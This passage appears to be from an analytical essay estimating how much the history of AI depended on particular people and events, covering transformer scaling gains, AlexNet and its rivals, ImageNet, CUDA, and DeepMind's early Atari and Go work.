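The team then compared transformers with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time, at several sizes. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to 2023 computing budgets, the team estimated that the switch to early transformers reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352.

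Another factor of 3.7 came from a better rule for dividing computation between a larger network and more training data. OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws had recommended too little data, and DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected them in 2022. Smaller improvements brought the total gain to a factor of 3,360. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule made up 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale, and the value of both depended on the size of the training run.

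These are large extrapolations. The biggest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3, and a small error in a curve's slope becomes a large one over that distance. The total also falls short of Ho and colleagues' figure by a factor of 6.5, and better data or many small inventions might explain the gap. But the experiments directly show that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the smallest scales, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in total, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware over ten years.

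This makes it hard to divide the credit between the transformer's inventors and the people who paid for scaling. The transformer would have been a modest improvement without large training runs, and those runs would have achieved much less without it, so each group can claim most of the combined gain.

More recent language models show a similar dependence on scale. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. It separated the effects of computing power, improvements shared across the field, and techniques particular to one company. Computing power accounted for 77% of the best model's performance at the start of the period and 88% at the end. Shared algorithms improved 7.5-fold, while the computing power used by the top models grew almost 5,000-fold.

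That growth figure is probably too high for the industry as a whole, because the comparison starts with Meta's Llama 2 70B even though OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4. Mertens and colleagues also found large differences between companies in how efficiently they trained small models. Their results suggest that no company's private techniques were decisive for the best models. If so, the absence of one company would have delayed progress mainly if nobody else had spent as much, and the regression cannot show whether somebody would have.

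Estimates of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of a two- to sixfold improvement per year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists an estimate of 3.2-fold per year based on the prices of open models, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. It also lists an older result for image recognition, in which the computation needed halved every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. A rival that needed algorithms ten times better to match a result would have waited 3.3 years at the low end of the Safety Report's range and 1.3 years at the high end.

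Some of these rates also assume that an improvement helps equally at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes this in its main estimate but notes that the gains may otherwise be much larger for bigger computing budgets. In that case, a rate measured on the largest models would be too high for a history in which nobody had scaled up.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as computing power keeps growing. If it stops growing, capabilities eventually stagnate. The paper also offers a different explanation of the evidence, that researchers developed algorithms for large computers because they had large computers. With less computing power, they might have looked for methods that worked better on small computers, as academic laboratories partly do today. Without the big spenders on computing,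 researchers might therefore have developed different algorithms, not just the same ones later.

### Structured judgement

Informed people can consider evidence that the other methods leave out, such as whether a particular rival had the confidence to start. Their judgement is most useful when everyone answers the same precise question. For example, "If Musk had died in January 2015, when would a nonprofit AGI lab with at least $50 million have opened?" is better than "How much did Musk matter to OpenAI?", which is too vague. Each person should give a median date and a range, and allow for the possibility that the lab would never have opened.

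The answers could be collected through a forecasting tournament. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes one in which 170 people forecast threats to humanity. About half were experts and half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They first answered alone, then discussed their forecasts within their own group and revised them. Next, experts and superforecasters debated in mixed teams and revised their forecasts again. Finally, everyone saw the arguments and forecasts of other teams.

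After dozens of hours of work, the experts and superforecasters still disagreed greatly. Clancy used their forecasts about engineered diseases to derive a yearly risk of extinction, which was 140 times higher for the experts than for the superforecasters. For yearly deaths, the difference was 20-fold. Discussion helps people share evidence, but they may still disagree when the evidence is thin.

Answers to counterfactual questions also can't be checked against what happened, because nobody will ever observe 2015 without Musk. The tournament could promise prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030 because those years would arrive. The organisers also rewarded some participants for predicting their peers' answers. This could work for counterfactuals too, but it rewards agreement rather than truth.

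The people who know most about an event also tend to have a stake in it. Founders may exaggerate how much depended on them, while critics and former rivals may say that anyone could have done it. Even honest people can misjudge the competition, as structural biologists did when they overestimated their risk of losing a race. Participants should list the likely substitutes and estimate a chance for each before giving a final number.

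The method of combining the answers also matters. If three people estimate delays of six months, one year and ten years, the median is one year and the average is almost four. The median is a reasonable best guess at the date, but it does not reflect the possibility of a very long delay, which may account for most of a person's expected impact. Publishing all three estimates is safer.

Even a careful estimate may have a wide range. Rethink Priorities estimated that the wait for another model like GPT-3 would have been six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months, if OpenAI had not published the relevant papers. This estimate assumes that OpenAI and its earlier work still existed, so it does not measure the impact of OpenAI's founders.

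### When a delay disappears and when it lasts

All four methods estimate the delay to one event. The delay to a later goal, such as AGI, can be much shorter, because that goal may also depend on other parts that arrive later. Suppose a product needs both a new network design and cheap chips. If the design exists in 2017 but the chips will not be cheap enough until 2020, finding the design two years later does not delay the product.

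Hardware overhang, which is computing power that has become cheap but is not yet in use for a method, can also shorten a delay. Suppose a goal requires a training run of 1,000 units of computation. A laboratory begins in 2015 with one unit and quadruples the size of its runs every year, so it reaches the goal in 2020. Without that laboratory's founder, a similar one would have begun in 2017 with the same budget. If computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, the later laboratory can start with 2.25 units. At the same fourfold growth, it reaches 1,000 units in about 4.4 years, so the two-year delay shrinks to about 17 months.

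The delay could shrink further. If investors saw how much cheap computing power was available and let the later laboratory grow eightfold a year, it would need just under three years and still finish in 2020. Whether this happens depends on money and confidence as well as hardware.

AI costs have sometimes fallen fast enough to make such catching up plausible. Rethink Priorities estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, and that Meta paid $1.7 million for the equivalent run of its replica two years later. Part of the saving came from new Nvidia chips that were up to six times more efficient. But Nvidia improves its chips partly because AI laboratories buy them. If removing a founder also removed many of those customers, hardware might have improved more slowly, and the overhang would have been smaller.

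A delay lasts when each step needs the results of the one before. If three such steps each take 18 months, a two-year delay to the first also delays the last by two years. If the field also loses a second person, who would have saved a year on the next step, the total delay is three years. Extra computers don't help much if the field lacks people with experience, such as engineers who have already trained a large model or investors who have seen one work.

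Some algorithms, too, can be discovered only after a large training run. The transformer's advantage was much smaller in small experiments than in large ones, and the error in OpenAI's scaling laws arose partly because the models used to derive them were too small. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms might make small models worse and large ones better. Researchers could not recognise the value of such an algorithm without a large training run, so postponing that run would also postpone the discovery and anything that depended on it.

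## Whether the deep-learning revival needed its particular researchers

Neural networks went out of fashion in the second half of the 1990s and stayed unpopular for more than a decade. Hinton told VentureBeat that as late as 2007 people thought it inappropriate for a conference to have two papers on deep learning. By 2013, he said, nearly all computer vision research had switched to neural networks.

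Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever changed researchers' minds about deep learning by winning the 2012 ImageNet contest with their network, AlexNet. Their win is easier to examine than most such events because the contest's organisers published every team's score, and several rivals recorded in dated papers which chips they had and what they planned to do next.

### What AlexNet was

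Each team in the contest received about 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, then had to classify photographs it had not seen. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and the organisers counted an error only if all five were wrong. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reported an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%.

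AlexNet was a convolutional network, which slides the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture and so needs far fewer weights than a network that treats every position separately. It had eight layers, 650,000 neurons and 60 million parameters. Krizhevsky trained it on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, sold to video gamers for about $500 each. Training took five to six days, with about 90 passes through the photographs.

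The 15.3% error rate came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images. A single network that used only the contest's images got 18.2%, still eight percentage points better than the runner-up.

Most of the design was old. The Japanese researcher Kunihiko Fukushima had proposed the layered arrangement in 1979, and by 1989 LeCun's team was training such networks with backpropagation, the method that works backwards from an error in the output to find how each weight should change. The more recent ingredients were these:

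- **Rectified linear units:** neurons that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. In a small test, a network of these learned six times faster than one with the usual neurons.
- **Dropout:** switching off a random half of the neurons in some layers at each training step, which discourages the network from memorising its examples.
- **Two GPUs:** dividing the network between two cards, which allowed a larger network and cut the error by 1.2 points.
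- **Smaller adjustments:** a way of balancing the activity of neighbouring neurons, worth another 1.2 points, and a change in how the network condenses its image data, worth 0.3.

The last three gains add up to 2.7 points. Without them, a single network might have had an error of about 21% and would still have won easily. The faster neurons probably mattered more. Krizhevsky spent a year adjusting and retraining the network, and if training had been six times slower, each run would have taken about a month.

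Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led a rival group in Switzerland, disputes that even these two ideas were new. Schmidhuber (2021) traces the neurons to Fukushima in 1969 and dropout to a method from 1990, and argues that nobody needed either to win a vision contest. His group's victories support this argument for small images, but they are weaker evidence about ImageNet, which the group never entered.

### Rivals with the same chips

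At least four other groups were working towards large neural networks for images. At Stanford, Raina, Madhavan and Ng trained networks up to 70 times faster on a GPU than on a dual-core processor (*Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, 2009). They cut the training time for a network with 100 million parameters, more than AlexNet had, from several weeks to about a day. But the network learned from unlabelled images, so it found recurring patterns without learning to name anything.

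In December of that year, two researchers in Bonn came closer to AlexNet's design. Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, sped up convolutional networks about a hundredfold. They already had two desktop machines with eight GPUs each, and wrote that they would next use several GPUs at once on high-resolution photographs of natural scenes, which is a fair description of what AlexNet did three years later. But they reported only one test, which used 24,300 small training images of toys, and the 8.6% error was unremarkable. The Swiss group later got 2.53% on a version of the same collection.

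Schmidhuber's group was the strongest rival. In January 2011, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues were already using the GTX 580, the card that later trained AlexNet (*High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, 2011). Their network won a Chinese handwriting contest in May 2011 and a traffic sign contest that August. It misclassified 0.56% of the traffic signs, compared with 1.16% for people and 1.69% for the best other program, from LeCun's team. It won two more contests in 2012. The second, on detecting signs of cancer, was in September, weeks before AlexNet's victory.

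The group had also worked at nearly ImageNet's scale in the number of examples. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) trained a network on 938,679 handwritten Chinese characters in 3,755 classes. But each character was a grey image of 48 by 48 pixels, or 2,304 numbers, whereas AlexNet took in 150,528 numbers per photograph. The results impressed specialists and won contests but did not persuade most vision researchers, who wanted to see results on ordinary photographs.

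Google had the most computing power. In June 2012, *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) described a network with a billion connections, trained for three days on 1,000 machines. Andrew Ng, who co-wrote the Stanford GPU paper, was one of the researchers. The network learned from ten million images from the internet, again without labels. Google had money, engineers and photographs, but had used them on a method that turned out to be less effective for this purpose.

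Speech recognition could also have led to a revival. In 2009, Hinton's group trained a speech network on Nvidia graphics cards, and the results were good enough that he told an audience of a thousand researchers to buy the cards. Microsoft, IBM and Google took up neural networks for speech over the next three years. Deep learning therefore had commercial users before AlexNet, though success in speech did not by itself show vision researchers that they should change their methods.

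The rivals' records allow a rough estimate of the delay without AlexNet. Suppose four groups (Schmidhuber's, LeCun's, the one in Bonn, and Ng's at Stanford and Google) each had a 20% chance per year of producing something as convincing. Together they would produce such results at a rate of about 0.8 a year, so the average delay would be about 15 months.

The 20% is a guess, and it may be too high, because no team entered a deep neural network in the contest in 2010 or 2011. If the combined rate had been 80% throughout, the chance of two such years in a row would have been only 20%. The rate was presumably rising as chips improved, so an average delay of one to two years seems reasonable.

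The 2013 contest shows how easy it was to repeat AlexNet's result once it was public, but it doesn't show that the delay without AlexNet would have been shorter. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that 24 teams took part, more than in the three previous years combined, and that the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. Nine entries had lower error rates than the 16.4% AlexNet scored using only the contest's images, including one from Andrew Howard, a consultant who worked alone. But these teams already knew about AlexNet, and many cited its paper as the basis of their entry.

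### Krizhevsky's code and Sutskever's conviction

The two students contributed different things. *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a history published by the Computer History Museum, reports that Sutskever expected neural networks to keep improving with more data and saw ImageNet as the chance to test this. In 2011 he persuaded Krizhevsky to try. Krizhevsky had already written fast GPU code for small images, and he extended that code and trained the network in his bedroom at his parents' house. Hinton summarized their roles as "Ilya thought we should do it, Alex made it work".

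Like Sutskever, other researchers saw promise in larger models. Raina and colleagues had argued in 2009 that larger models might perform much better, and Schmidhuber's group wrote that its networks reached their full potential only when big and deep. But no rival applied this idea to ImageNet, even though the data had been available for two years by the time Sutskever proposed doing so.

Krizhevsky's code may have been harder to replace. On two GPUs, it went through 1.2 million photographs in about an hour and a half. The Swiss code needed 3.4 hours for 0.94 million much smaller images. The comparison is rough because the networks and the number of GPUs differ, but one reason for the gap is that Krizhevsky's program adjusted the weights after every 128 images. The Swiss program adjusted them after every image, so the GPU had much less to do at once. Schmidhuber's group would probably have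 had to rewrite its code or wait for faster chips before it could compete on ImageNet.

Krizhevsky also published his code, so his absence would have slowed later researchers too. Without either student from 2011 on, the switch to deep learning in vision would probably have come six months to two years later. The six-month estimate depends on LeCun's group entering the 2013 contest anyway. The group did enter, with an error of 14.2%, but nobody knows whether it would have entered, or done as well, without AlexNet's example.

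### Hinton, LeCun and Bengio

The usual argument for Hinton's importance rests on his persistence. He held posts at four institutions between 1976 and 1986 because few departments wanted research on neural networks, and he kept working on them through two periods when most colleagues had given up. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published the paper that popularized backpropagation. Seppo Linnainmaa had already published the basic technique in 1970, Paul Werbos had proposed using it, and LeCun had published a related method in 1985. Several researchers clearly discovered backpropagation independently, so if Hinton had been absent in the 1980s, the field would mainly have lost an effective advocate.

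LeCun spent a year with Hinton in Toronto and moved to Bell Labs in 1988. By the mid-1990s banks were using his networks to process cheques, and at one point the system read more than 10% of those deposited in the United States. The networks then failed on larger and more complicated images because there was too little data and computing power. Others had already found parts of his approach. Alex Waibel combined convolution with backpropagation for speech in 1987, two years before LeCun's best-known early paper. Without LeCun, convolutional networks would probably still have existed, but they would have lacked their main practical success during the years when most researchers ignored them.

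The effect of the three men's work together in the 2000s is harder to judge. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started a programme on neural computation, which Hinton directed and which included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. The programme paid for meetings and some research. All three already had university posts and would very likely have stayed with neural networks without it, so its main effect was probably to attract younger people and give them colleagues.

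In 2006 Hinton and two co-authors published a way to train deep networks one layer at a time. Each layer learned patterns in unlabelled data before the next was added, and labels were used only at the end. Bengio's group soon published its own work on the method. This pretraining persuaded many researchers that deep networks could be trained. The early models were small. The examples that Raina and colleagues list had fewer than four million parameters.

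AlexNet's main networks did not use unsupervised pretraining. Schmidhuber's group had shown in 2010 that a deep network could do without it, and its 2012 paper showed the same on larger problems. Schmidhuber's *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013) also describes a deep network that he pretrained on unlabelled data 15 years before Hinton's circle published its 2006 work on pretraining. Deep learning turned out not to need the 2006 technique, but the work was important for the people it brought into the field.

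Those people included some of the rivals who would have had to replace Hinton. Ng's group at Stanford used its GPUs to speed up Hinton's 2006 method, and Ng then took part in Google's unlabelled-image project. Krizhevsky's master's thesis in Toronto produced CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs on which Schmidhuber's group later demonstrated its networks. If Hinton had left the field in 2005, Ng's group might have worked on something else, and Schmidhuber's group would have had one less way to show that its networks worked.

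Without Ng's group, the three groups left in the earlier calculation have a combined rate of 60% a year, which gives an average delay of 20 months. If the smaller field also halved each remaining group's chances, the average delay would be 3.3 years. A delay of one to four years seems a fair estimate for Hinton's removal in 2005. This is longer than the estimate for either student because Hinton supervised both and influenced some of their rivals.

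Fewer people depended on LeCun and Bengio for the 2012 result, so removing either one in 2005 might have delayed it by less than a year. This understates what they did for the field afterwards. Removing LeCun, Bengio, Hinton and all their students might have delayed the result by two to six years. Schmidhuber's group and the one in Bonn were both good, but they would have faced a sceptical profession almost alone.

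LeCun told VentureBeat that he had "very little doubt" that people would eventually adopt such techniques. He was right, but his confidence was about whether this would happen, not when, so it is compatible with a delay of ten years.

### Fei-Fei Li and the labelled images

Fei-Fei Li conceived ImageNet in 2006, when vision researchers mostly worked on better algorithms and small collections of pictures. A mentor told her she had taken the idea too far. She had checked the 9,000 images in her earlier collection, Caltech 101, herself over a few months. For ImageNet, she and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to check the images. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people to do small online tasks, reduced this to about two years, with three people checking each image.

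Digitopoly's *Book review*, an economist's discussion of a history of DeepMind, adds that the US National Science Foundation gave Li half a million dollars in 2009 "when no one else would". The review treats this as a triumph of public funding, but Li's team published the first version of ImageNet that same year, after two years of work that had nearly exhausted her laboratory's budget. The grant probably mattered more for enlarging the collection and starting the contest in 2010 than for creating ImageNet. Without it, there might have been a dataset but no contest for AlexNet to win publicly.

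The substitutes for ImageNet were poor. The main existing contest, PASCAL VOC, had 19,737 images in 20 categories in 2010, while the first ImageNet contest had 1.46 million images in 1,000 categories. Two years later, PASCAL had grown by only about 2,000 images. A collection called TinyImages had 80 million pictures, but they measured 32 by 32 pixels and nobody had checked the labels. Sets of a million labelled images did exist elsewhere, such as the Chinese characters that Schmidhuber's group used, but they weren't the kind vision researchers cared about.

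The next large set of carefully labelled photographs was COCO, which appeared in 2014 with 328,000 images. Its creators had ImageNet as an example, and without it they might have worked later or on a smaller scale. But Mechanical Turk was open to everyone, and photographs were accumulating on the internet. A technology company could also have paid for labels once speech recognition had shown what neural networks could do with labelled data.

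In a later epilogue, Krizhevsky and colleagues call the dataset the "essential missing ingredient", which is barely an exaggeration for the 2012 result. Without it, the revival as a whole seems more likely to have been delayed by one to four years than lost permanently. The delay would be closer to four years if nobody else had thought a big dataset worth the trouble, and most researchers didn't when Li began.

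### Nvidia and CUDA

Nvidia released CUDA, its software for using graphics cards for other calculations, in 2007. Investors disliked the expense, and by the end of 2008 the company's share price had fallen by 70%. Downloads peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years. Jensen Huang kept funding CUDA, but he had weather simulation and oil exploration in mind and did not foresee that its most important use would be deep learning.

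Researchers had trained neural networks on graphics cards before CUDA. Schmidhuber lists a 2004 project that made an ordinary network 20 times faster and a 2006 project that made a shallow convolutional one four times faster. These programs were hard to write and change. *Machine Learning FAQ* notes that early GPU versions of convolutional networks, including some from 2009 and 2010, were mostly written for one fixed design. With CUDA and newer chips, the Bonn and Swiss groups made their networks about 60 to 100 times faster and could try many designs.

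The best candidate to replace CUDA was OpenCL, an open standard for programming graphics chips that several companies published at the end of 2008. Its designers already knew CUDA, so it might have come later or in a less convenient form if Nvidia had not gone first. Even with a two-year delay, researchers would have had good tools by about 2010.

The other way to train big networks, as *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* explains, was to use large clusters of ordinary processors. Google was already using them, but they were far too expensive for a university laboratory. If ordinary processors were 100 times slower and computing power per dollar grew 1.5-fold a year, a laboratory with AlexNet's budget would have had to wait about 11 years to afford the same training run, while Google could have paid for it immediately.

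Losing CUDA might therefore have delayed the revival by one to four years, and would probably have moved it from universities into a few large companies. Removing only Huang would be a smaller change, because Nvidia's engineers would remain. But a chief executive who worried more about the share price might well have cancelled CUDA in 2008.

### Three unorthodox people or cheap chips

Understanding AI credits the boom to "three visionaries", Hinton, Huang and Li. The opposing view is that cheap GPUs and large datasets made it nearly certain. Hinton leans towards the second view. He told VentureBeat that the progress was "all on the back of the progress in computer hardware". Fortune (2023) reported that he regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". His opinion deserves slightly less weight because his regret gives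 him a reason to think himself replaceable.

Each view fits a different period. Before about 2009, the three were doing work that few others wanted to do. Customers were not asking for CUDA, and other researchers doubted that ImageNet would be useful. Without Li or Huang in 2006, cheap chips and large datasets might not have appeared when they did, because the two helped to produce them.

By 2011 suitable graphics chips were on sale, ImageNet's images were free to researchers, and several capable groups were training deep networks. A result like AlexNet was then very likely within a few years, whoever achieved it. The researchers who combined the chips and images were more replaceable than the people who had supplied them, although the researchers became more famous in AI.

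The table gives rough delays to the general adoption of deep learning in computer vision, which happened in about 2013.

| Who or what is missing | From | Likely delay | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krizhevsky or Sutskever | 2011 | 6 months to 2 years | Whether a rival would have tried ImageNet |
| Hinton | 2005 | 1 to 4 years | How many rivals depended on his work |
| LeCun or Bengio (one only) | 2005 | Less than 1 year | Their influence on younger researchers |
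| Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and their students | 2005 | 2 to 6 years | Whether two European groups could have persuaded the field |
| Li | 2006 | 1 to 4 years | Whether a company would have paid for labels |
| CUDA | 2006 | 1 to 4 years | How soon other tools would have appeared |

These ranges rest mostly on judgement, and perhaps one in three would prove wrong if history could be rerun. The delays should not be added together. If the lack of a dataset had held the field back until 2015, losing Krizhevsky as well might have made no difference, because faster chips would by then have made his code less important.

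Progress after a late start would probably also have been faster. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error rate fell to 6.7% in 2014 and 3.57% in 2015, the latter below a trained person's rate of roughly 5%. In 2015, two separate groups published closely related designs for much deeper networks within seven months of each other. A field that started in 2014 or 2015 would have had better chips and many of the same people, so a two-year delay in vision might have shrunk considerably by the end of the decade.

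The particular researchers had a more lasting effect on where the expertise went. Within months of the contest, Google paid $44 million for a company that consisted of Hinton and his two students. Hinton stayed at Google for a decade, while Sutskever, one of the students, left after a few years to help found OpenAI. If Schmidhuber's group had produced the decisive result instead, companies competing for deep-learning researchers might have tried to recruit first from its laboratory in Lugano.

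## Whether a lab like DeepMind would have appeared without its founders

DeepMind, then a two-year-old London start-up, was one of the bidders Google beat for Hinton's company. It offered $10 million, according to *DeepMind往事* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded DeepMind before AlexNet, when few investors would fund AI research, and their stated aim was to build AGI. The economist Shane Greenstein writes in his review for Digitopoly that there was "nothing else quite like it" at the time. That fairly describes the people and methods they combined, but at least one other company started in the same year as DeepMind with the same aim.

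### What was unusual in 2010

Hassabis first mentioned DeepMind in public in August 2010, at a San Francisco conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis proposed to build AGI by copying the brain's general methods, such as the way it replays experiences during sleep. He rejected the two usual approaches, which were to write down all the rules of thought or to copy the brain's physical wiring. The first had disappointed researchers in the 1980s and 1990s, and he considered the second the wrong level of detail.

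DeepMind combined this idea with video games and reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards for good results and gradually shifts toward the actions that earn more. Games suit the method because they have scores and a computer can play them millions of times. Each of these pieces already existed. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM had used reinforcement learning to train a neural network that played backgammon nearly as well as the best human players. DeepMind was new in being a company that put the pieces together in pursuit of AGI and did not need to sell anything for years.

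Hassabis knew both games and brain research. He had programmed the hit game Theme Park as a teenager, run his own studio until it closed in 2005, and then taken a PhD in neuroscience at University College London. He was also good at recruiting. Hodson suggests that DeepMind's greatest achievement may have been hiring the best researchers early, many of them from Europe, where Google and Facebook were less focused.

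Legg had a theory of what the company was trying to build. His doctoral thesis defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and DeepMind later tested its programs in a similar way, on dozens of different games. He also knew the small circle of people who took AGI seriously, including Peter Thiel, the company's first large investor. According to the *Shane Legg* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, his job came to include supervising recruitment, choosing research priorities and leading safety work.

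Suleyman, a friend from Hassabis's school years, was not a researcher. Greenstein describes him as the right-hand man who got things done. He later led DeepMind's work with hospitals. According to a LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, he was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board.

Some of the three founders were probably harder to replace than others. Another capable organiser could have done much of Suleyman's early work, though DeepMind might have cared less about hospitals and oversight. Legg was something of a substitute himself. According to a review on the blog Millicosm, Hassabis turned to him because David Silver, a friend from the games studio who later joined DeepMind and led its work on Go, still felt burned by the studio's failure. Without Legg, Hassabis could have found another scientist, but he would have had more trouble reaching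 investors. Legg might not have started a company without Hassabis. In 2009, Legg had instead suggested a parent organisation that would fund several AGI teams and drop the ones that made no progress.

### Who else was trying

The closest match to DeepMind was Vicarious, which Scott Phoenix and Dileep George founded in California in 2010. Fifty Years, an investment firm that Phoenix later joined, says he started it to build AGI when nobody was funding AI companies. George drew on the brain for ideas, as Hassabis did, and the roadmap on Vicarious's website ended with human-level AI. The company eventually raised more than $250 million from investors including Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos.

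Vicarious took a different technical approach. George built vision models whose structure imitated the visual cortex, and expected them to need far fewer examples than ordinary neural networks. In 2013 the company announced that its software could read Captchas, the distorted words that websites use to keep programs out. Fifty Years also says that Vicarious beat DeepMind at Atari games, but this refers to work from 2017, mostly on altered versions of one game. Vicarious then turned to industrial robots, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, bought it in 2022. Although Vicarious had the aim, the money and the patience, it produced nothing as influential as DeepMind's main results.

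George had earlier co-founded Numenta with Jeff Hawkins, who had made his fortune in hand-held computers. Hawkins wanted to understand how the neocortex works and build machines on the same principles. He could afford to wait for results, but his team was small and had little interest in reinforcement learning.

Google Brain, which began in 2011, had excellent engineers and more computing power than any other candidate. It was meant to make neural networks work at large scale, preferably in ways that helped Google's products, and had no mandate to build AGI.

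Universities had most of the talent. The Swiss institute where Schmidhuber worked had trained Legg and several of DeepMind's early researchers, and Schmidhuber had long said he wanted to build a machine cleverer than himself. In 2014 he and some colleagues founded NNAISENSE, a company to develop general-purpose AI. By then Google had paid hundreds of millions of dollars for DeepMind, so NNAISENSE is weak evidence of what he would have done without that example.

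There were also small projects devoted to AGI, such as Ben Goertzel's OpenCog. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives an idea of who belonged to the AGI community in 2009. Of the 21 people who answered questions at the community's annual conference, 11 were academics, including six PhD students.

| Candidate | AGI as the aim | Talent | Money | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious | Yes | Small, able team | Little at first, ample later | Yes |
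| Numenta | Partly, through brain theory | Small team | Modest | Yes |
| Google Brain | No | Yes | Ample | Uncertain |
| University groups | A few | Yes, but scattered | Little | Yes |
| Small AGI projects | Yes | Limited | Very little | Yes |

In 2010, no other candidate had everything needed to start a similar lab. By 2014, the missing pieces were easier to get, because AlexNet had made investors and technology companies eager to pay for neural networks. The founders' head start mattered most between those years, when they could hire researchers whom few other companies wanted.

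### Atari

In December 2013 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published a program that learned to play seven Atari games from the screen image and the score. A convolutional network estimated how much reward each possible move would bring in the long run. During training, the program nudged each estimate towards a target:

Target = reward received now + discount × best estimated value of the next situation

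The discount, a number just below one, makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose it is 0.9, a move earns 1 point, and the best follow-up is worth 10. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 10, or 10. If the network had valued the move at 6, training raises that estimate toward 10. Over millions of moves, the estimates for earlier moves come to reflect the later rewards they made possible. The program also stored its experiences and learned from random samples of them, much as Hassabis had said the brain does in sleep.

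The same network, with the same settings, outscored earlier programs in six of the seven games. It beat a skilled human player in three: Pong, Breakout and Enduro (AI Magazine, 2021).

Other researchers were close to this result. The Q-learning formula dates from Christopher Watkins's 1989 thesis. Long-Ji Lin had a program relearn from stored experiences in 1992, so that idea didn't depend on Hassabis's neuroscience. Martin Riedmiller's group in Germany had been combining neural networks with Q-learning since 2005, and a group at the University of Alberta released the software for testing programs on Atari games in 2012. In July 2013, five months before DeepMind's paper, researchers at Schmidhuber's institute described a network that learned to drive a simulated racing car from images, although they trained it with a kind of artificial evolution rather than Q-learning.

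Several of the most likely rivals were working with DeepMind. Riedmiller co-wrote the Atari paper, and Mnih had studied under Hinton. Without DeepMind, these people would have had much of the same knowledge but stayed in universities or joined other companies. Someone would probably have built a similar program within one or two years.

### Go

Go has too many possible continuations for a computer to examine them all. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to judge who was winning, and it searched ahead mainly along the promising lines. The first network learned from about 30 million positions in human games and then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in October 2015, and Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016.

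The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Dr Demis Hassabis FREng* repeats the common claim that AlphaGo's success came a decade early. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, had guessed that it would take about ten years. The best programs then needed a head start of about four stones against a strong professional. But in December 2014 two teams independently showed that convolutional networks could predict the moves of good players. One team was Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey at the University of Edinburgh, and the other came from DeepMind, Google Brain and the University of Toronto. Coulom made his guess before either paper appeared, so it reflects how surprising the new method was, not how far ahead of its rivals DeepMind was in using it.

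Facebook was DeepMind's nearest rival in Go. In November 2015 Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu described Darkforest, which also combined a move-predicting network with search. It played like a strong amateur and lacked AlphaGo's second network, which judged positions. AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui, but DeepMind kept the match secret until January, so Facebook's progress up to then was not a response to that victory, though it may have drawn on DeepMind's 2014 paper.

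Other teams caught up quickly once they knew what was possible. In November 2016 a new version of the Japanese program Zen won one game out of three against Cho Chikun, a former champion. By early 2017 Fine Art, from the Chinese company Tencent, was beating top professionals online. These teams had a published method to work from, so the delay without AlphaGo would have been longer than the year or so they took, and two to four years seems likely. Google might have continued the work, since Sutskever, then at Google Brain, had co-written the 2014 paper on predicting moves.

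The influence of the 2016 Go match on later events is easy to exaggerate. OpenAI opened three months before the match, yet Hassabis told Fortune in *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026) that the match started the modern AI era, "including things like OpenAI".

### Protein structures

AlphaFold is the strongest case for DeepMind's importance, though it too built on others' work. Biologists had known since the 1970s that a protein's sequence should determine its shape, and they ran a public contest in predicting shapes every two years. By 2017 Jinbo Xu's group in Chicago had shown that deep networks could predict which parts of a protein touch. DeepMind extended this approach and won the contest in December 2018 with the first AlphaFold. About a year later David Baker's group at the University of Washington published a program that did better on the same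 proteins.

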